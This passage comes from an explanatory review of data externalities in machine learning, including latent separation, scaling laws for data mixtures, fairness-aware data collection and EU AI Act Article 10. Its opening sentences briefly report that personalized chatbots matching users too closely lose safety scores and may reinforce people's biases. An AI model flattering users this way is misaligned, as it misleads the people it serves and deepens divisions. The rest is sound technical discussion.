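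A second objection is that a model can match people's preferences too closely. When Dong and colleagues trained reward models on individual users' choices, the models' scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. They also warn that personalized chatbots could reinforce people's biases and deepen political divisions. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for everyone may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

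## Can the effect be predicted before data are collected?

The experiments described so far measured the effect of a group's data by training models on it. A hospital deciding whether to pay for another hospital's records would want to predict that effect before buying them. A useful prediction would include whether the records would raise or lower accuracy, by how much, and for which patients. It should also depend on the amount of data, since group B's examples can help group A at first but harm it as more are added.

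The number of training examples from a group and the current model's performance on that group are two possible predictors that are easy to check. Many methods for making models fairer rely on the plausible assumption that a rare or poorly served group would gain the most from more of its own data.

### Do low representation and low accuracy predict the benefit?

Alloula and colleagues tested these signals in their reallocation experiments, which used four datasets: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments. For each attribute, such as sex or X-ray angle, they split the examples into two groups and did nine training runs on each of 11 mixes of the groups. They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the training data and averaged the two slopes.

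In the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means a group's accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The table gives some of the slopes in percentage points. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples.

| Dataset | How the groups differ | All layers trained | Only last layer trained |
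|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Angle of the X-ray | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Random split | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions | Source collection | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
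| Comments | Mention of race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Comments | Random split | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Two randomly chosen groups should have a slope of zero, so the random splits show how large a slope noise could produce. For skin lesions and comments, noise could account for about one point. The researchers fit straight lines partly because the power law that Rolf and colleagues used for each group gave very unstable estimates.

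They then compared three explanations for the differences in slope. A group might gain more from a larger share if it was rare in the starting model's training data, if the starting model did badly on it, or if its positive and negative labels were very unbalanced. None of these explanations held in every dataset. For skin lesions, all the correlations were close to zero. In the X-ray data, patients with support devices such as tubes made up less than 20% of the starting data, but increasing their share brought no improvement.

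Despite that overall verdict, low accuracy correlated significantly with the change in loss for X-rays (0.52) and comments (0.93), and the less accurate groups tended to gain more in both cases. Label imbalance also correlated very strongly with the change in loss for comments. These signals are hard to separate in the comments data, because comments that mention race or sexual orientation are both rarer and more often toxic than the rest.

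### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that the slope depends on how differently the starting model represents the two groups. The model's last layer turns each example's embedding into a prediction. If sick men and sick women have similar embeddings, and so do healthy men and healthy women, a last layer trained only on men should work for women too. If the embeddings differ between men and women, the model needs examples from both groups.

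In the coloured-digit experiment, for example, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, so colour was irrelevant. The embeddings of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. Accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when the further training included few of them, while accuracy on red or green digits barely depended on that colour's share of the further training data. The groups were equally common, had the same mix of labels and started with the same accuracy, so none of the three usual explanations could have predicted the difference.

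The researchers measure separation by total variation distance. Take any region of the space of embeddings, and compare the share of each group's examples that fall inside it. The distance is the largest gap that any region can produce:

For examples with label y, the total variation distance (TV) between groups A and B is the largest absolute difference, over all regions S of the embedding space, between the probability that a group A example's embedding falls in S and the probability that a group B example's embedding does.

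The measure of separation is 0 if the two groups' embeddings have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Comparing only examples with the same label prevents a difference in base rates from counting as separation.

Suppose the distance is at most ε for both labels. The researchers prove that if two models share the same embeddings and differ only in their last layer, then for either group,

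|difference in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|.

In the proof, a last layer divides the embeddings into a region it labels positive and one it labels negative. For each true label, the share of a group's examples in either region is within ε of the share for everyone. The group's accuracy is therefore within ε of overall accuracy under each model, and the two gaps add up to at most 2ε. If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy differs by one point between the models, the group's accuracy can differ by at most 11 points.

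The theorem guarantees that a group's share matters little when separation is low, but not that it matters a lot when separation is high. The guarantee is also loose. For most groups the limit was between 0 and 25 points, whereas the slopes with only the last layer trained never exceeded two points. The steep slopes came from training all the layers, which falls outside the theorem because it changes the embeddings.

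A low measured distance doesn't strictly provide the theorem's guarantee, because Alloula and colleagues compared the groups on one number of the embedding at a time and averaged the results. Two groups can match on every number separately and still differ completely. For example, the first two numbers might always have the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other. Small samples, by contrast, inflate the measured distance. Even random splits of the skin-lesion data had a distance above 0.25.

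### How well does separation predict sensitivity?

Separation correlated significantly with sensitivity in all three real-world datasets. When the researchers trained every layer, or trained the whole model from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. There were only five or six groupings of the skin lesions and of the comments, though, so a correlation in those datasets has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant.

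To test whether separation causes sensitivity, the researchers trained an X-ray model with a penalty that pulled the groups' average embeddings together. This lowered the measured separation by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. A model that has lost that much useful information might respond less to any change in its training data, so the result is only weak evidence that separation causes sensitivity, and the researchers call it preliminary.

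A more practical test used two radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. Groups defined by imaging factors, such as X-ray angle, had the most separated embeddings, followed by groups defined by age, ethnicity and sex. Alloula and colleagues predicted that balancing the data used for further training would matter most for the imaging groups. Balancing by angle or type of scan raised the groups' average accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

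A hospital adapting such a model could use this to decide which attributes to balance, but not whether to add another hospital's records, because every experiment kept the size of the training set fixed and compared only two groups at a time. The theorem's inequality holds for last layers trained on different amounts of data, since the proof assumes nothing about the training sets, but it limits only the size of a change, not its direction.

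### Scaling laws for several sources

Forecasting an actual loss requires a formula fitted to training runs. Hashimoto (2021), in *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, derived one that predicts loss from the size of a training set and each source's share of it. The formula uses a ratio of polynomials in the shares and can be fitted with a few training runs. When Hashimoto extrapolated well beyond those runs, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in loss on two standard tasks and 83% on harder translation and question-answering tasks. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023) argues that such formulas should let the rate of improvement vary with the mixture, because models improve at different rates on clean and noisy data.

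Most later work concerns the text used to train language models, where the sources are types of text such as code, books and web pages. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, tried four formulas and chose

loss on source A = c + k·exp(t_A·r_A + t_B·r_B + …),

where r_A and r_B are the sources' shares of the training set and the other letters are fitted constants. With three sources, they fitted it to 24 mixtures and tested it on eight others. The average error was 0.037 for code and less than 0.01 for books and web pages.

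Ye and colleagues interpret a negative t_B as a sign that B's data help A. That reading is unreliable because the shares always add to 1. With two sources, k = 1, t_A = −2 and t_B = −0.5 give the same predictions as k = 0.37, t_A = −1 and t_B = 0.5, yet B seems to help in the first version and harm in the second. Only the difference between t_A and t_B is meaningful, and it describes the effect of replacing A's data with B's.

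Ye and colleagues also ran one test that comes close to forecasting a data externality. They continued training a small language model on mixtures of Python code and the kind of text it was originally trained on. From four mixtures, they predicted how much code the training could include before the model got worse at the original kind of text. Training with the predicted share of code left performance on that text about the same as before.

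Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include the model's size N and the total amount of data D in the formula itself:

loss on A = E + 1/(C_A·r_A^γ₁ + C_B·r_B^γ₂ + …) + a/N^α + b/D^β.

This additive law can reproduce the pattern from the clinic example. Let the share term be 1/(r_A + 0.5r_B) and the data term be 1/√D, with D in billions of tokens, and ignore the other terms. If A has 0.25 billion tokens, adding 0.25 billion from B lowers A's loss from 3.00 to 2.75. If A has 4 billion, adding 4 billion from B raises A's loss from 1.50 to 1.69.

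The share term does not contain N, so in this law a larger model reduces the loss but not the harm from B's data. That conflicts with the experiments on languages, in which the harm was usually smaller for larger models. In a second version, the joint law, the benefit of extra size and data depends on the mixture, but the share term is the same.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a formula from competition for model capacity. They assume that all sources require the same basic skills but different rare ones, and that a model learns whichever skills reduce its training loss the most until it runs out of capacity. A's loss is then

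E + c/x^b + s/n_A^a,

where x is the capacity devoted to A's skills and n_A is the number of A's examples. Adding B's data leaves n_A unchanged but shifts capacity towards B's rare skills, so x falls and A's loss rises. A larger model has more capacity for both, which shrinks the harm.

The same formula rules out any benefit to A from B's data, because Dai and Zheng assume that the model has already learned the shared skills. This may be reasonable for a large model trained on billions of tokens, but it would be a poor assumption for a language or a patient group with very little data, since those groups tend to gain the most from other groups' data.

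### Which formulas allow harm?

The choice of formula can determine the predicted effect before anyone fits the formula to data. The table compares how A's predicted loss changes under each formula when B's data are added and A's own data stay the same.

| Formula | Can B's data help A? | Can B's data harm A? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate improving curve for each source, added together | Yes | No |
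| ATLAS, with a fixed weight for each source language | Only if the weight is positive | Only if the weight is negative |
| Own-share law | Possibly, at first | Yes, eventually, whatever the source |
| Additive law | Yes | Yes, by an amount that does not depend on model size |
| Capacity law of Dai and Zheng | No | Yes, but less in larger models |
| Exponential law | Describes only swaps at a fixed total | Describes only swaps at a fixed total |

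*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) suggests a formula with a separate curve for each data source as a simple starting point, and recommends a better-suited formula where one exists. If each curve improves with more data, the formula can't predict that adding data from any source will hurt performance, so a developer who used it to plan data collection would get no warning of harm.

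The own-share law from *BiMix* (2024), (b/D^β + E)·C/r_A^γ, includes A's share but not the identity of the other sources. As other data accumulate, r_A shrinks towards zero and the predicted loss eventually rises, by the same amount whether or not the new text resembles A's. ATLAS distinguishes between sources but gives each language a fixed weight, so it can't represent text that helps at first and then harms.

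### How many runs do they need, and how far do they extrapolate?

Shukor and colleagues found that about ten mixtures were enough to fit the law for three or four sources, and about 20 for six or eight. Fitting can still take a lot of computation, because researchers usually train several sizes of model on each mixture. In the paper's main language experiment, which used far more mixtures than the minimum, the small runs took about four times as much computation as training one model with 7 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues trained 40 very small models, then trained three larger sizes on 20 of the mixtures. *RegMix* instead trains 512 models with a million parameters each and fits a general-purpose regression to the results. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), formulas in which the best mixture depends on scale need more observations for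 a stable fit.

The laws extrapolate fairly well to larger models. Shukor and colleagues fitted theirs to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 and 7 billion. The additive law's average error, as a percentage of the loss, ranged from 0.3% on web text to 4.5% on Wikipedia. The joint law roughly halved the error on Wikipedia but doubled it on code.

Having many sources makes prediction harder. In *Aioli* (2024), the exponential law explained 99% of the variation in loss on average across six datasets. Dai and Zheng compared six formulas on 64 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. The exponential law had an average error of 7.0%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law and 1.5% for their own best formula. With 17 sources, fitting the exponential law means estimating 19 constants per source from fewer than 64 mixtures.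 The own-share law has only two constants per source, and its error was 3.0%. Either the sources affected one another only slightly, or 64 mixtures were too few to show how.

Many externalities are small enough for an error of 1.5% to matter. When Foroutan and colleagues gave rare languages a larger share of the training data, the loss on English rose by about 1.2%. A law with a typical error of 1.5% could easily get the sign of that change wrong, unless its errors on the two mixtures happened to be similar. Dag and colleagues report smaller errors in a narrower test. They applied their laws to two new sets of 12 languages without refitting them, and one version had a typical error of 0.012 to 0.014 in the loss, compared with the rise of 0.032 for English in Foroutan and colleagues' experiment.

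Most tests at larger scales also leave out the effect on each group. Researchers use a law to choose a mixture, train a large model on it and report the average result. Dai and Zheng fitted their law to models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for one with a billion. The resulting loss matched that of a mixture chosen with data from the larger scale. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, extrapolated much further, from models with at most 7 billion parameters to one with 55 billion. These were mixture-of-experts models, however, and the larger one used only 1.2 billion parameters at a time. The chosen mixture improved benchmark results by up to 3% over earlier methods, and finding it took half as much computation. Neither result shows that the law predicted every source's loss correctly, or that performance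 didn't get worse on any source.

The best mixture also depends on which kinds of text the model needs to predict well. *Chameleon* (2025) trained a model on one collection of text using a mixture that Ye and colleagues had optimized for another. That model predicted scientific papers and code better than a model trained on *Chameleon*'s own mixture, but it predicted books and web pages worse.

Shukor and colleagues assume an endless supply of fresh text from every source, but a small group may have so little data that a model must train on it many times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) fits a law that accounts for this repetition and tests it on a larger model than those used for fitting. An alternative formula that treated all tokens as interchangeable failed completely.

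### Comparing the predictors

The table also includes two measures of similarity. Shen and colleagues scored how easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' patients apart, and Chang and colleagues compared the grammar of languages.

| Predictor | What it needs | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low share of the data | A count of each group's examples | No significant link in any of three datasets | Rare X-ray groups that gained nothing from a larger share |
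| Low current accuracy | A trained model and labelled test examples | X-rays and online comments | Skin lesions |
| Latent separation | A trained model and labelled examples from both groups | Ranking attributes by sensitivity to reallocation, including in two radiology models | Unreliable for small groups, and gives no sign for added data |
| Hospital similarity | About 50 patients per hospital | Weak link with overall AUROC when training on the other hospital's data alone | Did not reliably predict accuracy for ethnic groups |
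| Language similarity | Descriptions of each language's grammar | Languages with little text | Similar languages did slightly more harm where text was plentiful |
| ATLAS | Hundreds of training runs | 82% of the variation in loss on new language mixtures | Cannot represent help that turns into harm |
| Exponential law | About 20 mixtures at several small sizes | A few types of text, and predicting when added code does harm | 7% error with 17 sources |
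| Additive and joint laws | 10 to 20 mixtures, usually at several sizes | Language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters | About 6% error on one set of image captions |
| Capacity laws | Small training runs on many mixtures | 1.5% error with 17 sources, and choosing mixtures for larger models | Dai and Zheng's version cannot represent help from another source |

Nearly all of these predictors need some data from the new source, so a hospital would have to obtain a sample before making a forecast. A small sample is enough for a similarity score, but a scaling law needs enough records to train models on several different mixtures. The hospital would also need enough test patients in each group, or the formula would mostly fit noise.

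## Whose data should be collected next?

A developer who can afford more training data has to decide which groups to collect it from. Groups differ in how much they gain from more examples, so it is usually not best to match each group's share of the population or to collect the same amount from every group, even when no group's data harm another group.

Collecting more data from poorly served groups has worked in practice. After the Gender Shades audit found commercial face-analysis systems inaccurate for certain groups, companies collected more data on those groups. Rolf and colleagues note that this often raised overall accuracy too.

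### A power law for each group

To plan collection, a developer needs an estimate of how much more data would help each group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used a separate learning curve for each one:

loss on group g = a·n_g^(−b) + d,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and a, b and d are fitted constants. The loss falls quickly at first and then levels off at d, however much more data of the same kind the developer adds.

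One study used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners the model misses) by 40%. Data on men and women increased together, so the result doesn't show which group's examples narrowed the gap. Extrapolating the trend to unlimited data still left a gap of about four percentage points in false negative rates and eight in false positive rates.

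Part of a remaining gap can be noise, meaning that even the best possible model would predict the outcome less well for one group from the available features. Chen and colleagues prove that equalizing the groups' expected errors then requires either new information about each person or some loss of accuracy. Among managers and executives, their model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. They suggest that this difference might shrink with finer job categories, which would require collecting more facts about each person rather than records of more people.

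Chen and colleagues' curve has no term for other groups' data. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf and colleagues added one:

risk for group g = σ_g²·n_g^(−p) + τ_g²·n^(−q) + δ_g,

where n is the size of the whole training set. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and σ_g² sets its size. Examples from any group reduce the second term, whose size depends on τ_g². The last term, δ_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponents p and q control how quickly the first two terms shrink.

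If each group has a separate model, τ_g² is 0 because each model learns only from its own group's data. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, σ_g² is 0. The earlier linear model with shared slopes and separate intercepts falls between these extremes.

### The best mix for the whole population

Suppose the developer can afford n examples and wants the lowest average risk across the population. Let γ_g be a group's share of the population and α_g its share of the training set. Changing the mix leaves n the same, so it doesn't affect the second and third terms of the law. After dropping a constant factor, the quantity to minimize is

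Σ γ_g·σ_g²·α_g^(−p), summed over the groups.

At the best mix, swapping a few of one group's examples for another's cannot lower this sum. The benefit of a slightly larger share must therefore be the same for every group, which means that γ_g·σ_g²·α_g^(−(p+1)) must be equal across groups. Solving for the shares gives

α_g proportional to (γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

If a minority makes up 10% of the population, p = 1, and both groups have the same σ², the groups' shares of the data should be proportional to √0.1 and √0.9, or 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority should supply 25% of the data. If the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, the minority's number doubles to 0.632 and its share rises to 40%.

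The next table compares three mixes when σ² is equal. It shows only the part of the risk that depends on the mix, in units of σ²/n.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority's risk | Majority's risk | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (matches the population) | 10.0 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| 25% (best mix) | 4.0 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 50% (equal amounts) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the minority's share of the training data from 10% to 25% lowers its figure by 60% and raises the majority's by 20%. The population average falls by 20%, so even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should collect more from the minority than its population share. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, with equal σ² and any number of groups, every group of below-average size should get at least its population share.

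How much more data the minority group should get depends on the exponent p, and p = 1 is probably too high. In the researchers' fits to five datasets, p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. If both groups had the same exponent within that range, the 10% minority in the example would get between 10% and 19% of the data instead of 25%. The fitted exponents also differed between groups, so the simple formula doesn't apply exactly.

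### What the formula leaves out

The term for the total amount of data disappears from the calculation, so the best mix does not depend on how useful other groups' data are. The law also treats every example from outside a group as equally useful to that group, but in the face recognition experiments, African and Caucasian faces often helped other groups more than Asian or Indian faces did.

The law also cannot represent cases where data from one group harm performance on another, because both of its data-dependent terms can only shrink as data are added. Rolf and colleagues note a counterexample of their own, in which removing the SONIC skin images seemed to improve accuracy on other studies. They suggest extending the law with a separate sample count for each of the other groups.

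This problem would not necessarily show up as a poor fit. The researchers required every fitted σ, τ and δ to be zero or more, so if outside data did harm, the closest available fit would have τ near zero. For older skin-lesion patients, τ was near zero, and the researchers took this to mean that younger patients' images had little effect, but a small harm could produce the same value.

### Planning a collection from a pilot sample

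A developer can estimate the law's constants from a small sample before paying for a large one. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with Goodreads book reviews, from which a model predicts a rating from one to five. They drew 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews, fitted the law to them and calculated which mix would give the lowest loss for the worse-served genre. They drew a new training set with that mix and repeated the procedure ten times.

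On average, the planned mix gave a lower loss on the worst-performing genre than using equal amounts of each genre or their natural shares. This held for new training sets one, two, four and eight times the size of the pilot, and the loss on the whole population did not rise. However, the recommended share for one genre varied widely between the ten pilots.

| Reviews in the new training set | Lowest recommended share | Highest recommended share |
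|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 14% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% | 82% |

For a publisher collecting 40,000 reviews, each of the lowest shares amounts to about one review. One pilot would have led the publisher to collect a single review from the genre, and another nearly 33,000.

The recommendations are extreme partly because the aim is to lower the worst loss. If the forecast loss is higher for fantasy than for history at every mix, the best plan under that aim is to collect almost only fantasy reviews. A slightly different pilot can reverse that ranking. The law was also hard to fit to these reviews. Even with far more data than the pilots had, the estimate of σ for fantasy was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69.

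The pilots probably did well on average because many mixes gave similar results, so a badly estimated mix lowered performance only slightly. In a task where the mix matters more, the same errors could lower performance substantially. Rolf and colleagues advise caution, especially when the planned collection is much larger than the pilot.

### Counting the effects on other groups

A rule for collecting data could include externalities by counting how an example changes every group's risk. One simple version, offered here as an illustration, is

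value of data from group s = Σ w_e·(fall in group e's risk)/(cost of the data), summed over the evaluation groups.

The collector chooses the weights w_e to match their aim. They can use population shares to minimize average risk, or put all the weight on the worst-served group to help that group most. A group's term is negative if the data raise its risk.

Suppose groups A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the population, with error rates of 5%, 8% and 12%. The table shows how each error rate would change, in percentage points, after adding 1,000 examples from one group. All the numbers are invented.

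| Data added | A's error | B's error | C's error | Population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from A | −0.3 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.17 |
| 1,000 from B | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.29 |
| 1,000 from C | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.0 | −0.01 |

A collector who counted only each group's benefit from its own data would choose A. A's improvement adds 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21 points, to the population average, compared with 0.16 for B and 0.10 for C. B is the best choice when the effects on all groups are counted, because its data also help A and C. C's data barely improve the average, because the losses they cause for A and B nearly cancel C's gain.

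At equal prices, C's data are the best purchase for a collector who wants to help the worst-served group. But if C's data cost twice as much as B's, the same money buys only about half a point of improvement for C, and B's data become the better purchase. B's data are also the only data in the table that make no group worse off.

Filling in such a table is hard because it requires training a model with and without a sample from each source. Measuring latent separation first could narrow down which groupings are worth testing. Detecting a one-point change takes about 3,200 test cases per group, and most of the changes in this example are smaller than one point. The effects also change as data accumulate, so B may be the best source today but C may be better after several thousand more examples from B.

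### Sampling from the worst-served group

Because a plan made in advance can be unreliable, another approach is to collect data in stages and adjust along the way. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) studies how to collect a fixed total number of examples this way, choosing the group for each new example based on the data so far, so that the final mix minimizes the highest group risk.

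Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, use a simple procedure:

1. Start with an initial model.
2. Measure its loss for each group on a separate set of comparison examples.
3. Draw a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on that example.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then average the parameters of all the models along the way.

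For logistic regression and similar models, the worst group's expected loss provably approaches the lowest value that any model of that type could achieve. After T steps, the remaining gap is at most the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√T and a term for errors in measuring the groups' losses. Collecting four times as many new examples halves the first term. The second term depends on the group with the fewest comparison examples, and collecting more training examples does not reduce it.

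The researchers tested the procedure on existing datasets instead of collecting new data, and in that setting it works much like reweighting. On about 100,000 hospital records of patients with diabetes, it predicted readmissions for the two oldest age groups with less error than ordinary training did. On two smaller datasets, the worst group's loss fell while the other groups' losses typically rose. A developer who keeps all the old data and retrains on the enlarged set might see smaller losses for the other groups. An earlier draft of the paper studied that version.

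The procedure can waste a budget on a group whose outcomes are inherently hard to predict. If the group's loss stays highest however the model is trained, every new example will come from that group. Abernethy and colleagues propose drawing some examples from the whole population, with a probability that the developer sets. This limits the waste, but it doesn't show whether the group's high loss comes from too little data or from noise. Chen and colleagues' learning curves could help distinguish the two, since a curve that has flattened suggests that more of the same data won't lower the loss.

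The procedure can also fail because of externalities. It collects more data from the worst-served group, but another group's data may help that group more. Gwilliam and colleagues' networks recognized Asian faces better after training on African or Caucasian faces than after training on Asian ones. Collecting more photographs from the same Asian dataset might therefore have been a poor way to improve accuracy for Asian people. In the invented example, the procedure would choose C's data without accounting for its price or the harm to A and B.

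A small group with 40 comparison examples could look like the worst-served one by chance, and a developer could spend a large part of the data-collection budget on it before noticing the mistake.

### Slice Tuner

Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, describe a system that also considers how quickly each group improves and what its data cost. They call the groups slices. The one-shot version trains models on random subsets of the existing data, measures each group's loss and fits a power law to it. It then finds the purchases d₁, d₂ and so on that minimize

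Σ Lᵢ + λ·Σ max(0, Lᵢ/A − 1),

where Lᵢ is the loss that the curve predicts for group *i* after the purchase and A is the current average loss. The first sum favours low losses overall, and the second penalizes groups that remain above the average. The developer chooses λ to set the balance between the two, and the purchases must use up the budget exactly.

This version assumes that one group's data do not affect another group's loss. Tae and Whang found otherwise when they trained a model to classify face photographs by race. They added photographs of white men and kept the other groups' data the same. White women's loss fell, but the loss for most other groups rose, probably because white men and white women share a label. Training on more faces labelled "white" would make the model more likely to give that label to anyone.

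The iterative version therefore buys data in stages. It limits how much each purchase can change the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest group divided by the size of the smallest. Suppose two groups have 10 examples each, and the best way to spend the full budget is to buy 10 more for the first and 40 more for the second. This would give the groups 20 and 50 examples and raise the ratio from 1 to 2.5. If the ratio can change by at most 1, the system buys only half as much, 5 and 20, which brings the ratio to 2. It then refits the curves before spending the rest.

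Collecting data in stages generally gave better results. In a test that added 6,000 images of clothing, the average loss fell from 0.423 to 0.327 with the one-shot version and to 0.300 with the most cautious iterative version. In another test, collecting equal amounts from every group would have required a budget 15% to 100% larger to reach the same loss. The advantage over equal amounts was smaller for faces. After 3,000 more photographs, the loss was 0.547 with Slice Tuner and 0.554 with equal amounts, a difference only slightly larger than the margins of error.

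On the clothing images, increasing λ from 0 to 10 reduced the average gap between a group's loss and the overall loss from 0.160 to 0.112, but raised the overall loss from 0.284 to 0.317.

Refitting the curves lets the system respond to externalities after they occur, but the system never estimates which groups' data affect which other groups. The imbalance ratio measures only how uneven the data have become, so it would rise by the same amount whether the new faces helped white women or harmed everyone else. The fitted curves always fall as a group's own data grow, so the system cannot predict harm before a purchase or identify when buying B's data is the best way to help C.

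Tae and Whang may make this worse by shrinking all the groups' data together when fitting the curves, instead of one group's at a time, to save computation. If C improves mainly because of B's data, C's curve will still look steep, and the system may buy more of C's data for a benefit that came from B's. The shortcut was 11 to 12 times faster and gave similar results on the clothing images, but the error could matter more where externalities are large.

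Slice Tuner also needs enough examples to measure each group's loss. It still beat equal collection when each type of clothing started with only 30 training images, even though the curves were noisy. But the experiments used another 500 images per group to measure the loss. Hospital 458 could not have set aside that many examples for patients recorded as "Other", because it had only 132 of them.

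### Cost, consent and poor labels

Examples often cost more to collect from some groups than from others. When Tae and Whang paid online workers to find face photographs, a photograph of an Indian woman took about 105 seconds to find and one of a Black man about 68 seconds, so the researchers counted the first as 1.5 times as expensive. The difference could be much larger for medical records if few hospitals treat many patients from a group.

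The price of data does not include the burden on the people who supply it. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can subject a group to extra surveillance or take place without its members' consent. The workers in the face experiment could take photographs from any website, so the people pictured had no obvious chance to refuse.

Externalities make it harder to decide who should bear this burden. In the invented example, B's data are the best purchase for the population partly because they help A and C. B's members would give up some privacy for other people's benefit as well as their own, and it isn't clear that having the most useful data is a good enough reason to ask them.

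More data also cannot correct labels that are wrong in the same way each time. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which are a poor measure of crime where police stop members of some racial groups more often. A model could predict arrests equally well for every group and still reproduce the bias in policing. Collecting more arrest records from the worst-served group would make the model better at predicting arrests without correcting that bias.

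Rolf and colleagues point out that a formula might recommend collecting many more examples from a small group because the model or its features suit the majority better. A very high recommended share can therefore be a warning sign, and improving the features might help more than collecting more data.

### What does the EU require?

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. A combination of datasets can meet these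 requirements even if no single dataset does.

Developers must also assess how much data they need, look for gaps, and examine the data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce such biases.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept these requirements but changed the rules on sensitive data, such as ethnicity. Developers of high-risk systems could already use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The amendment moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. It doesn't require the newly included groups to look for bias.

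This permission to use sensitive data has six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organization must record why it needs the sensitive data. It must also restrict their reuse, control who has access, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The permission could help a hospital, which needs patients' ethnicity to measure group risk. But a hospital relying on it could not send those records to another hospital, so some of the experiments on pooled data would be difficult without another legal basis.

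The EU AI Act's requirements for training data do not apply yet. The amendments postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. High-risk AI covered by EU product laws has until 2 August 2028, the expected date of the last main milestone in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

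Article 10 does not specify what share of the data each group should supply. "Representative" could mean matching the population, in which case the 10% minority in the earlier example would supply 10% of the data, although supplying 25% would lower the risk for both the minority and the population as a whole. It could also mean equal amounts from each group, but in Gwilliam and colleagues' face experiments the balanced set gave neither the highest average accuracy nor the smallest gaps between groups. The phrase "sufficiently representative" leaves room for a developer to choose a different mix and justify it by the system's purpose.

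No definition based on each group's share of the data can guarantee that one group's data won't worsen results for another, because that also depends on the model and on how the sources differ. Article 10's duty to look for bias addresses this harm more directly. A developer could meet part of that duty by training a model with and without a new source and comparing the results for each group, but the article does not specifically require this test.

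Requiring representative test data may not be enough to detect harm to a small group. Detecting a one-point change takes 3,200 patients from the group, so if the group makes up 5% of patients, a representative test set would need about 64,000 patients. A developer who wants to know how new data affect a small group should over-represent it in the test set and report its results separately.

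## Do reweighting, fairness methods or separate models remove the harm?

A developer who finds that one group's data worsen a model's performance for another group can keep the data and either train a second model without them for the harmed group or give them less weight in a single model. Either approach can remove all of the harm in simple cases. But on real data, methods meant to be fair to every group have often done no better than ordinary pooled training, and some have made every group worse off.

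### Undoing an externality with a second model

In principle, a developer can undo any negative data externality at no cost to people outside the harmed group. Rolf and colleagues prove this with a second model, trained on the best smaller set, that serves only the harmed group *e*. If that set is a random sample with sizes m₁, …, mₖ, the group's expected risk is

R̄ₑ(m₁, …, mₖ) = R̄ₑ(n₁, …, nₖ) − Δₑ,

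where Δₑ is the size of the largest externality on the group. Everyone outside the group gets the same predictions as before, so no group without members in *e* is affected. Group *e* can therefore gain at least Δₑ.

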